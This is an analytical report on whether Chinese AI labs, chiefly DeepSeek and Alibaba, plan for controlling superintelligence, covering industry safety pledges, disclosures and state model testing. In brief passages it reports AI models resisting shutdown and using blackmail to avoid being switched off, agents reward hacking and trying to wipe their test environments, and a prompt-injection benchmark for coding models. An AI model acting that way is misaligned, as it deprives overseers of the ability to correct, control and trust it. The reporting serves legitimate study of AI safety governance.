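Singer sees the Chinese pledge as a sign that leading developers in the two countries are converging. The pledge and the Seoul commitments both cover red-teaming, transparency about what models can do, and dedicated safety organisations, sometimes in identical language. He infers that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the pledge. He also notes that China often launches a domestic initiative in its own political vocabulary shortly before it joins an international one. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from Britain's AI summit.

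If the pattern held, the domestic pledge would be a step towards signing the Seoul commitments. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign them at the Paris summit in February 2025, but DeepSeek and Alibaba still hadn't signed nine months after the summit.

He also argues that the 2024 commitments might turn into law. AIIA working groups made recommendations on AI in 2019 and 2020 and drew up an industry pledge. Both became the basis for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. So far there is little sign of this happening for control of AI. The filing standard that took effect just over ten months after the 2024 commitments dropped the earlier sentence about AI that deceives people or copies itself.

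Singer himself points out that the Chinese text lacks the red lines that are the core of the Seoul commitments. He suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show it was embracing AI, after its crackdown on technology companies did lasting damage. If he is right, the omission was partly a political choice, so it is poor evidence of what the companies' engineers think about the risk.

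Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied to Singer six months later, objecting that the two sides may be using the same words for different activities. The filing standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so when companies promised in December to red-team their models, they already knew what the regulator would want from such tests. A key body in drafting the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as potential forms of extremism.

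Colville also tested three models from companies that had signed the pledge. He asked them in English for exchange programmes on Uyghur cultural preservation, which the sample questions would class as a danger to national unity. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named no programmes and said the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes and also praised the government's efforts.

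The chatbots' answers are very weak evidence of what the signatories thought they were promising. A model has to follow China's content rules to complete its filing, so all three would probably have answered the same way even if their developers had never signed anything.

CAICT then asked the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025 of how they were implementing the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests. Concordia AI reports that the request referred to two American frontier safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk. An organiser interested only in forbidden content would have had no reason to mention these frameworks, so CAICT, at least, had a broader idea of *anquan* than Colville's account would suggest.

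Singer's account of where the wording came from is therefore well supported, and Colville is probably right about how companies mostly apply it, since so much of their testing is done to pass the filing. But their disagreement matters little for superintelligence, because even on Singer's reading, the companies adopted the parts of the Seoul text about teams, tests and transparency and left out the part about when to stop.

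### The July 2025 revision

On 26 July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release of an expanded version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. In its announcement, CAICT highlighted the addition of international cooperation on safety governance and the prevention of frontier risks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the first five commitments stayed the same. The new seventh commitment is for companies to take part in international dialogues and share what they have learned about assessing risks.

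The sixth commitment, on frontier research, changed the most. Companies now promise to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in frontier fields, and to prevent its abuse in high-risk scenarios. Concordia AI observes that the text doesn't define these risks and no longer mentions agents or embodied AI. The phrase "uncontrollable elements" is also gone. The revision therefore gives more attention to frontier risks in general but less to loss of control, because the new language covers only misuse by people.

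At the same session, Yu warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Alibaba's precautions for Qwen4-Max in 2026 addressed the same four dangers and fit the revised commitment well. A lab that took its priorities from the commitment would work on preventing misuse of its models and could reasonably leave the control of superintelligence for later.

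Both the 2024 and 2025 versions of the pledge came out in English as well as Chinese, and the English was evidently meant for foreigners. The 2025 Chinese text describes self-discipline as a key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), which the English text changes to "the trust of the international community". If there are disclosures that appeared only in Chinese venues, they must be in what the companies reported afterwards.

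### What the companies disclosed

CAICT and AIIA set up a Chinese-language website for the signatories' reports. According to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, 18 companies disclosed what they had done, and the site presents 43 typical practices. The topics include the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. This is far more than an English-language search of the labs' own websites would suggest, and it is evidence that the signatories do some safety work.

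However, Concordia AI describes the disclosures as brief, relatively generic summaries of common practices, with no detailed insight into what any individual company does. CAICT's report doesn't name the 18 companies or link the 43 practices to individual companies. There were 22 signatories by that time, so at least four had apparently disclosed nothing, and readers can't tell from the report whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu was among them.

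The report describes the safety practices of only one of the three, Alibaba, in two short passages. Alibaba has an organisation for AI safety governance and manages risks throughout a product's life, with compliance requirements for personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. DeepSeek appears mainly as the developer of a model that other people use. In one example, Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, required no password by default, which left DeepSeek's model open to anyone on the network.

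The Alibaba example illustrates the advice that companies should set bottom lines for a product's intended use, but the example for the next piece of advice, that companies should decide how much frontier risk they are willing to accept, is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. When CAICT's researchers discuss testing models for deception, they also cite methods from Anthropic, OpenAI and several smaller Western groups, such as disguising a test as a routine task or monitoring a model's written reasoning. They mention no Chinese developer there.

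CAICT had collected the signatories' disclosures, and in its report it thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for their guidance and support. If a Chinese lab had supplied a threshold for dangerous autonomy or a test for deception, CAICT would probably have included it, since the report was intended to promote good practice in Chinese industry. The labs might have asked CAICT to keep such material confidential, but the simpler explanation is that CAICT had no Chinese example to use.

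The report does discuss superintelligence safety. CAICT's researchers describe one experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in seven of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs to avoid being switched off. They mention the October 2025 scientists' statement on superintelligence, and end by warning that a future AI might surpass human intelligence, or even become self-aware, with no guarantee that it would act in humanity's interests. However, these warnings come from a state think tank, and the models it names are American.

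### Was DeepSeek absent from a second round?

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* states that some companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" when the July 2025 conference "reiterated" and slightly expanded the commitments. If that were true, it would suggest that DeepSeek had become less committed to the pledge just as the text began to mention frontier risks.

Another possible explanation is that there was no second round of signatures. CAICT released the new framework in the name of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose founding members were universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. Its announcement included the full text but no list of companies, so Alibaba and Tencent were absent from it, as was DeepSeek. The announcement described the next steps, disclosure and testing, as work that CAICT would do with the companies that had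 signed.

The list of signatories on CAICT's website also supports this account. In July 2025, Concordia AI found that the list still had the original 17 companies, including DeepSeek, plus five new ones, so DeepSeek hadn't withdrawn. *AI Frontiers* gives no source for DeepSeek's supposed absence.

The claim that DeepSeek was absent from the pledge is probably mistaken, and it shouldn't count as evidence that DeepSeek backed away from its promises. DeepSeek may, however, have been one of the signatories that disclosed nothing in July 2025. CAICT could settle the question by naming the 18 companies in its report.

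### Fifteen models, few names

CAICT also tests models itself and publishes results in Chinese. In July 2025 it published safety evaluations of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Ding summarises the results and calls the tests intriguing, but notes that CAICT reported most of its results without naming the models.

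The tests covered models that write code. CAICT's January 2026 report describes what appears to be the same benchmark, with more than 15,000 test items in nine programming languages and 13 attack methods. The testers take fragments of real open-source projects and try to trick the model into following malicious instructions. A high-risk rating would therefore mean, roughly, that a model too readily helps attackers, not that it pursues aims of its own.

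Eleven of the 15 models received a medium or high risk rating. The ratings are anonymous, but DeepSeek and Zhipu together supplied only six models, so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been among the 11. The figures don't show who made the two high-risk models, the information a customer would most want.

CAICT sometimes names the models it tests. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which it described as a new type of content security risk. Yet when it reported that inducement attacks had raised one model's rate of harmful output by 200%, it identified the model only as a domestic reasoning model from 2025. There is no obvious rule for when it withholds a name. One plausible reason for the anonymity is that CAICT depends on companies' cooperation and would lose participants if it embarrassed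 them. For its 2026 tests, it invited companies to register their models, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results.

These results also correct Ding's earlier judgment that CAICT's benchmark had shrunk. He has since written that he was wrong because he had missed the detailed assessments of coding models. He missed them even though he reads Chinese, translates such documents for his newsletter and was reviewing Chinese safety evaluations at the time. A less specialised reader could easily miss other material, so claims that no Chinese-language material exists on a subject deserve some caution.

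### How much of the silence is a matter of language

If labs were disclosing their safety policies in Chinese venues, a search in Chinese should find thresholds or test results that are missing in English. It does find test results. The ratings of the 15 models were available in Chinese months before Ding summarised them in English, and the 43 practices are evidence of safety teams and red-teaming that an outsider might have assumed did not exist. But few of these findings would change SemiAnalysis's low count of published safety results, because SemiAnalysis only counted results for named models and CAICT mostly left the names out.

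The two versions of the pledge and CAICT's long report on how to implement it contain no Chinese company's threshold for loss of control, and no description of what such a company would do if it reached one. The Future of Life Institute, which gathered evidence for its index until June 2026, likewise found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Zhipu. One of the index's seven reviewers was Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, so the panel did not depend wholly on English sources. The Future of Life Institute also sent each company a survey that could have uncovered an obscure Chinese document, but only Zhipu of the three replied.

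The venue explanation therefore accounts for a fair amount of the labs' silence about safety in general, but almost none of their silence about superintelligence. It explains Alibaba's silence better than DeepSeek's or Zhipu's, since CAICT describes some of what Alibaba does. Reporting to CAICT can't explain Moonshot's silence, because Moonshot never signed the pledge and so had no reason to report under it.

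The details that CAICT requested for March 2025, such as team structures and test datasets, were more specific than the short summaries it later put online. Some companies may therefore have sent fuller answers than the public has seen. If so, outsiders can't read those answers because they are confidential, and knowing Chinese would not help.

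## DeepSeek and the habit of keeping a low profile

DeepSeek signed the December 2024 pledge, but outsiders can learn little about any one company's views from a text that 22 companies share. For DeepSeek's own views on AGI, they depend on two interviews with its founder, a conference appearance by one of its researchers, its technical papers, and the leaked transcript of a meeting with investors.

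| Date | Occasion | Subject | Does it concern superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liang Wenfeng's interview with Waves | Why a hedge fund would build large models | Only AGI, as a research goal |
| July 2024 | Liang's return to Waves | AGI as the company's "destination" | Only AGI, as a research goal |
| November 2025 | Chen Deli at the World Internet Conference | Jobs and social disruption | Partly: AI that does most human work, but not loss of control |
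| April 2026 | Technical report on V4 | Design, training and performance | No |
| July 2026 | Leaked transcript of an investor meeting | The route to AGI, money and chips | Yes, including AI that helps to build better AI, but not the dangers |
| September 2026 | Technical report on V4.1-Flash | Reward hacking by agents, among much else | Indirectly |

### Two interviews and a conference

By January 2025 Liang had given interviews only to Waves, a brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). In Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) he said his team had tried many fields before succeeding in finance, and that AGI was probably one of the hardest things it could attempt next. A year later he said "our destination is AGI", using the English acronym, as Chan notes. He could pursue such a distant goal because High-Flyer paid for everything. ChinaTalk's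 *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the 2024 interview, describes a company with no plans to raise outside money.

In February 2025 Liang met Xi Jinping at a televised symposium. Nobody from DeepSeek then addressed the public for about nine months, according to Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively*, which cites Reuters. The company next spoke publicly in November, at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Five other companies sent their chief executives, but DeepSeek sent Chen Deli, a senior researcher, who said he was pessimistic about AI's future impact on humanity, as RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported.

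Chen expected AI to start replacing some human work within five to ten years and take over most of it within ten to twenty. Technology companies would then have to act as "defenders", according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*. He also wanted them to tell the public which professions were likely to disappear, DigiTimes reported in *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*.

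An AI that can take over most human work would meet the common definition of AGI, so Chen came closer to the subject than anyone else at DeepSeek has in public. But AI could cause mass unemployment while doing what its owners want, whereas a plan for controlling superintelligence has to deal with AI that acts in ways they don't want.

Chen may have said what worries him most. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", and someone who thinks of it that way would naturally worry about jobs first. He may also have picked a safe subject. The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang writes in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that concerns about job losses and scams can appear in Chinese public debate, especially when the speaker frames them as responsible governance.

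### Safety in the technical papers

A longer version of the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model includes a ten-page safety report, according to BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Unveiled*, a developer-site post that is not a strong source. *DeepSeek V4*, the April 2026 report, has separate sections on Chinese writing, search, office tasks and coding agents, but none of its headings on training and evaluation mentions safety.

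The V4 report describes the sandboxes in which agents practise. A single cluster runs hundreds of thousands of them at once. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* highlights three features that matter for training agents: the sandboxes load quickly, an interrupted exercise can resume without repeating its earlier steps, and the same software works with several kinds of sandbox. All three make training faster or more convenient. A sandbox can also contain an agent that misbehaves, but Hugging Face's account is about how the system helps with training, so it is little help in judging how well these sandboxes would contain one.

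The V4.1-Flash report comes closer to the control problem because it discusses reward hacking. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including cheating. According to TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, DeepSeek found that its agents occasionally exploited newly published software vulnerabilities and that some tried to wipe their test environments.

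DeepSeek disclosed this openly. Its launch announcement of 10 September linked to the report (DeepSeek, 2026), and Concordia AI (2026) covered the company's countermeasures in its newsletter the following month. The passage does disclose AI behaviour that the developers did not intend, but it concerns superintelligence only indirectly, because the engineers could see what the agents had done and correct it. Much of the worry about superintelligence is that a more capable system might cheat in ways its developers couldn't detect, or resist correction.

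DeepSeek has acknowledged that individual bad actors could exploit open-weight models, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, an account of visits in May 2026. It still releases its models, and in its model card for V4 it applies its terms of service to customers who use the model through its servers, while anyone who downloads the weights receives them under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

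### What an executive gains and risks by speaking

A speech by the head of a Chinese lab on how AI might escape human control could attract recruits who care about the problem and improve the lab's reputation among foreign researchers. In the United States, such a speech might also influence policy. That benefit is smaller in China, where, Wang argues, experts can offer advice within permitted limits but the state decides what AI is for and how to restrict it.

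The possible penalties for speaking publicly are unlikely but severe, and the speaker can't know in advance exactly which remark would bring them. The best-known example is Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who told a financial conference in Shanghai on 24 October 2020 that regulation was holding back innovation and that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality. Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, was preparing to raise about US$34 billion in what would have been the world's largest share sale. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to begin, and in April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about US$2.8 billion).

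Ma then stayed largely out of public life for years. Wang calls this a five-year disappearance, which is a little too strong, since Ma appeared in a video in January 2021. He returned to prominence in February 2025 at Xi's symposium, which Liang also attended.

The speech may not have caused all of this. Regulators already had reasons to worry about Ant, which arranged a great deal of consumer lending while leaving most of the risk to banks, and the later crackdown also hit technology companies whose founders hadn't made such speeches. Ma's remarks may have affected the timing more than the outcome. But however much of the damage they caused, an executive who remembers that a founder criticised regulators and that his company's listing collapsed ten days later has reason to be cautious about speaking.

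Wang mentions a more recent case, in which the authorities barred executives of the Chinese AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its acquisition by the American company Meta. The government eventually blocked the deal. The case did not involve speech, which suggests that the danger lies in appearing too independent of the state, whether through careless words or other actions.

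The regulator's current approach also gives labs a reason to stay quiet. One person on the May 2026 trip heard that the CAC was taking a fairly hands-off approach to let the industry develop. According to Lingua Sinica, companies seem to assume that they should do as much as they can before they "get a tap on the shoulder". A lab in that position would not want to draw the regulator's attention to a new danger.

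Ma's example doesn't fully explain silence about superintelligence, because Ma attacked regulators. An executive could warn about loss of control without criticising anyone by borrowing the wording of the state's own AI Safety Governance Framework, which has discussed the subject since September 2024. Explaining why the company is building a system that might escape control would be riskier. Chen's appearance suggests that even gloomy remarks can be safe in the right setting. He has since posted publicly to recruit engineers for a DeepSeek coding product, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Starts Hiring for Agent Harness Team*, so the speech evidently didn't end his public role.

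### After the official endorsement

DeepSeek had more to lose after January 2025. That month Liang attended a government symposium with academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies, where he was invited to give his opinions on policy, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile published by Fidelity. R1's success gave China's leaders new confidence in the country's AI. They invited leading developers to high-level Communist Party meetings and encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

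Government bodies and businesses rushed to connect DeepSeek's models to their internal systems. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* calls much of this a fad, though some corporate customers seem to have stayed. Lingua Sinica found that the models' answers had moved visibly closer to the Party's positions since the leadership endorsed the company and government services adopted its models. Moonshot's and Zhipu's models discussed China's human rights record more readily. This suggests that official favour affects DeepSeek's answers, although the author cautions that this explanation needs more research.

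The state now seems to own part of the company too. In May, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that the Big Fund, a state-backed semiconductor fund, was due to join DeepSeek's first outside funding round. After visiting Shanghai in July, Graylin described DeepSeek as partially state-owned and wrote that its valuation depended partly on expected long-term state support. Neither account gives the size of the state's stake, but it must be less than a third because Liang owns 67.4%. He should therefore still be able to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

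A state investor with a minority stake can influence a company without any vote, for example by asking about a speech before the founder gives it. Foreigners might also hear a warning from a national champion as an admission by China. Graylin notes that Chinese companies with plans to expand abroad often resist state investment because it can become a liability there. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reported travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives, which would also remind people at the company that the state is interested in what they know and whom they meet.

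These ties help to explain the nine months of silence in 2025, but they can't have created Liang's habit of avoiding publicity. He had given only two interviews before DeepSeek became famous, both to the same outlet. The ties also give DeepSeek no obvious reason not to repeat the government's warnings about loss of control. If anything, repeating them should be easy for a partly state-owned company.

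### Open about engineering

DeepSeek is one of the more open AI companies anywhere, so general secrecy doesn't explain its silence about superintelligence. It gives away the weights of its main models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026), the V4 report is 58 pages long and names nearly 300 researchers and engineers, and readers of the list could identify ten contributors who had left.

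The company has even published its failures. The longer R1 paper describes two methods that DeepSeek tried and abandoned, according to BestHub's summary. One scored each step of a model's reasoning separately, but the scores were inaccurate and the model could exploit them. The other borrowed a search technique from the Go-playing program AlphaGo, but there were too many possible continuations of a text to search. DeepSeek also reported in the paper that training cost about US$294,000. In February 2025, according to ChinaTalk, it published an analysis of its business, saying that R1 earned US$562,027 on an average day at a profit margin of 545%.

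DeepSeek's record better fits a narrower habit of talking freely about engineering and products but avoiding society and policy. That would explain why Chen can advertise for engineers while Liang turns down interviews. Wang sees a similar pattern across the industry, in which founders build the technology and leave it to the state to say what it means. When people ask Wang Xingxing, the head of the robot maker Unitree, why he builds humanoid robots, he always says that it makes money.

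Chen's speech about society at a government event is an obvious exception, but it is weak evidence against the pattern because it was one appearance in many months, on a subject the authorities tolerate.

DeepSeek's habit of avoiding politics seems to explain its lack of speeches and essays on superintelligence better than its lack of research on control. Controlling superintelligence is partly an engineering problem, and a lab could publish tests for deception, methods of monitoring agents, or the results that would make it stop a training run, without discussing society or policy. The reward-hacking passage shows that DeepSeek is willing to describe misbehaving agents in technical terms. A company that only wanted to stay out of politics could therefore publish much of a control plan as an ordinary technical paper, but nobody appears to have found such a paper from DeepSeek.

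DeepSeek's employees can choose some of their own research, which makes the absence of safety research a little more telling. ChinaTalk reports that management tries to keep assigned tasks below half of employees' working time, and that they can spend the rest on any research that interests them if computing power is available. A researcher worried about losing control of AI could therefore start working on the problem without waiting for the company to set up a safety department. Perhaps nobody has wanted to, or someone has done the work and DeepSeek hasn't published it.

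### Four hours with investors

An outsider can only tell whether a company hides its views or has none by hearing what its leaders say in private. The closest available evidence is the leaked transcript, circulated in July 2026, of a four-hour online meeting between Liang and investors. Momentum Works, which published selected questions and answers in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording and that the translation may contain errors.

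Liang told the investors that AGI research came before consumer traffic and business revenue, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026). He planned to make each model useful to DeepSeek's own researchers first, so that it would help them build the next one faster. He thought the missing piece was continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training, and expected general intelligence to follow easily once that was solved. He saw no limit yet to the gains from larger language models, and thought AI could go beyond what humans know, as AlphaGo had when it played a move that no human had seen.

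This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, which the state's own framework linked two months later to AI that might exceed human control. Liang said that AI was so far helping DeepSeek's researchers and not yet working autonomously. Even so, the plan raises a control problem well before superintelligence arrives, because somebody has to check the work that one model contributes to its successor. ChinaTalk found that the dangers of AGI never came up during the four hours.

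Liang's view of how AGI will develop might explain part of this. He said AGI had "no critical point" and would arrive gradually. Frontier safety frameworks depend on thresholds, and someone who expects no sharp break may see little sense in choosing a stopping point. But Liang also called the process non-linear, because AI would speed up AI research. Many people who want thresholds worry about that acceleration, so his view doesn't remove the problem.

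Liang was candid about other sensitive matters in the same conversation. He said DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips" and so needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did. That remark is much more dangerous for a company to have on record than a general concern about AI safety. If Liang privately feared losing control of AI and kept quiet only out of political caution, one might expect the fear to have come up too.

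Even a seriously worried founder might have said nothing about the danger in that meeting, though. Liang was asking for money, and the investors had good commercial reasons to ask about chips and perhaps none to ask about extinction. Suppose a seriously worried founder had an even chance of mentioning the danger, while an unworried one would almost certainly have said nothing. Liang's silence would then about double the odds that he is unworried. That is modest evidence from a single meeting, and it applies more to Liang than to his staff.

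The public record therefore leans towards the view that Liang gives the problem little thought, but it doesn't rule out that he thinks about it and tells only colleagues. Private accounts from DeepSeek's researchers would help settle the question, as would the risk section of a stock market prospectus. The prospectus may be delayed, because Liang was reportedly so furious about the leak that he paused a new funding round and postponed the company's listing again.

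## Alibaba, which announces superintelligence without a plan for controlling it

Liang Wenfeng told investors in a closed meeting that AI would help to build better AI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, had said much the same in public ten months earlier. At the company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, he called AGI inevitable and only a beginning. Alibaba's ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people in every respect, according to *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (李, 2025), a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

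### Three stages and a budget

Wu described three stages in the development of superintelligence, according to the full English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). In the first, AI learned from people by training on text they had put online. In the second, which he thought had already begun, AI assists people by breaking the goals they set into steps and using software tools to carry them out. Wu thought agents and robots might one day outnumber people.

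In the third stage, AI surpasses people, and Wu named two conditions for reaching it. The first is direct access to raw data about the physical world. Car companies now plan new models from customer surveys and internal meetings, and he argued that an AI with all the underlying data from the vehicles could design a far better car. The second is self-learning, in which models would build their own training infrastructure, improve their data supply and upgrade their own architecture. Every interaction would adjust their parameters, and after countless rounds an early form of superintelligence would emerge. Wu gave no date for this.

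Such a system would be unusually hard to test. Developers can now test a finished model before releasing it, so customers use roughly the same model the testers examined. If every interaction changes the parameters, a good test result in March is weak evidence of how the system will behave in June.

Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about US$53 billion) to AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu promised to spend more, as Zhang (2025) reported for TMTPost. Wu expected the energy use of the company's data centres to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032, but he mentioned no spending on safety.

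### What Wu said about risk

Wu didn't mention loss of control, accidents, misuse or regulation in the speech. He came closest near the end, when he asked what would happen once AI had grown beyond human capacity: "how will we coexist?" He answered that "we are optimistic about the future", and gave the example of programmers who issue one instruction and have a finished system overnight. The condensed transcript that ChinaTalk published with an article by the technology writer Afra leaves out the question about coexistence.

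Wu said that people set the goals in the second stage, and that models in the third stage improve themselves and correct their own biases. Both remarks bear on control, though he didn't present them that way. He didn't say who would set the goals in the third stage or who would check the corrections, and a control plan would have to start with those questions.

Wu presented the stages again that November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where DeepSeek's Chen Deli expressed worry about jobs. According to Zhang (2025), Wu spoke about the "super AI cloud" that would supply the computing power. Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, also discussed computing power when he appeared with the founders of Zhipu and Moonshot at a Beijing summit in January 2026. He compared China's supply with America's, as translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

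Wu returned to the cloud conference in September 2026 and estimated that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people. He predicted that they would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much. Machines would then do 99.9% of all thinking, the figure he gives in Mint's *Alibaba launches new AI chip, CEO Eddie Wu calls it ‘most powerful’* (2026). He said that machine intelligence was no substitute for human intelligence. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026), he argued that machines already do 99.9% of physical work, and that this freed people for sport, much as the camera pushed painters towards Impressionism.

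The comparison with physical work leaves out the control problem. When engines took over the lifting, people still decided what to lift. If machines do nearly all the thinking, they will probably also do most of the deciding and most of the checking of other machines.

In *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, a long report on the conference for the Chinese news site DoNews, 李 (2026) writes that Wu wanted AI to align with human culture, taste and values. Wu used the verb 对齐, which Chinese researchers use for AI alignment. But he was arguing for models that understand voices, images and facial expressions, so he seems to have meant products that suit their users. The report includes no warning about superintelligence, although a journalist covering a product launch might well have left one out.

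### Thirty-three rounds of self-improvement

At the same conference, Alibaba announced progress on recursive self-improvement, which resembles the self-learning in Wu's third stage. In a press release, Alibaba (2026) described more than a month of "fully automated runs" in which its model Qwen3.8-Max designed training pipelines, validated data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors. The model completed 33 cycles. These cycles and other training techniques raised its score from 40 to 45 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

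Accounts differ on how much people took part. 李's DoNews report describes "zero" human participation, while Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) reports that Wu described "limited human involvement". The difference matters for control because an engineer who reads the results after each cycle, rather than only the final score, can stop the process if something looks wrong.

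According to DoNews, the model also evaluates the results of its own experiments. The Qwen team's own paper on reward hacking gives a reason to worry about this, because a model that designs and grades its own experiments has many chances to cheat. The Artificial Analysis score offers some protection because an outside firm measures it, but it measures capability, so a model could gain five points while also developing undesirable behavior.

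None of this is superintelligence, and a five-point gain after a month of work is modest, but Alibaba intends to go much further. Liu Dayiheng, who heads Qwen's work on language models, presented plans for Qwen 4, Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, according to the Indonesian report *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026). The later models would have 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion for Qwen3.8-Max, and Wu described them as steps towards superintelligence.

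### Safety work at Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute describes Alibaba's safety strategy as "two-layered", with the Qwen team responsible for model-level safety and Alibaba's security team forming the other layer. Presumably the Qwen team trains and tests the model's behaviour, and the security team protects the services built on it.

In September 2025, the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of small open-weight models that a company can run alongside its chatbot. One version reads a complete prompt or answer and labels it safe, controversial or unsafe. Another checks an answer as the chatbot writes it, so the company can cut the answer off partway. The categories include violence, sexual content, self-harm, personal data, politically sensitive topics and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Because Qwen3Guard classifies text, it would be of little use against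 a model that pursued a hidden aim while writing harmless-sounding text.

Alibaba gives some attention to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, but less than it gives to content and misuse.

| Alibaba's work | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Harmful or forbidden content, and some misuse |
| Compliance rules described by CAICT | Content, personal data and intellectual property |
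| Filtered training data for Qwen4-Max | Misuse for hacking |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear protections for Qwen4-Max | Misuse for weapons |
| Qwen paper on coding agents | Misalignment, as reward hacking |

The Institute also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment, but it still gave the company an F for existential safety. A developer can report honestly that its current model sometimes cheats without publishing a plan for what it would do if a much stronger model cheated more. The Institute found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel at Alibaba, so outsiders can't tell who has the authority to halt a self-improvement run or whom a worried engineer should approach.

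### A company that isn't shy

Alibaba talks about superintelligence more loudly than almost anyone in China, so a wish to keep a low profile can't explain why it leaves out control. It also had more reason than most to keep quiet. According to Afra, Jack Ma's 2020 speech was followed by a long period in which Alibaba and other large Chinese technology companies stopped offering grand visions and stressed compliance and stability. Wu had a reputation for reserve and was nicknamed Alibaba's "most mysterious Arhat" (an Arhat is a Buddhist saint). He still made superintelligence the subject of a major speech, so he must have judged the topic politically safe.

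Alibaba, like DeepSeek, could repeat official warnings at little political risk, which weakens even the narrower explanation that optimism about superintelligence is politically safe and warnings are not. In July, Xi (2026) asked in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* how people should "get along with thinking machines", which is nearly Wu's question about coexistence. He then called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Quoting him might still be commercially awkward, since customers could wonder why Alibaba was building something that needed an emergency plan.

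### A pitch to customers and investors

Alibaba sells computing power, and Wu's forecasts are also forecasts of demand for it. In the 2025 speech he argued that AI would run on enormous data centres, that only five or six cloud platforms worldwide could provide them, and that Alibaba would be among the leaders. He followed the same logic in the 2026 speech. Going from 3% of human thinking to 1,000 times all human thinking is growth of more than 30,000 times, and 李 observes that on Wu's reckoning this is more or less the future market for the AI industry.

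ChinaTalk's editor, introducing Afra's article, thought Wu seemed sincere in 2025 but suspected that cloud growth and Alibaba's rising share price best explained the new message. The shares rose again, by 5.1%, on the day of the 2026 speech. Alibaba also unveiled a new chip that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors were responding to the talk of superintelligence in particular.

Remarks by the company's chairman, Joe Tsai, also fit this account. In March 2026 he said that the winner in AI would be whoever got it most widely used, not whoever trained the strongest model. 陳 adds in *繞開晶片弱項！蔡崇信曝中國AI優勢靠三張底牌* that companies such as Alibaba use open models to attract cloud customers, who bring in the profit. Tsai's view is hard to reconcile with superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal, unless that goal is partly a way to sell cloud services.

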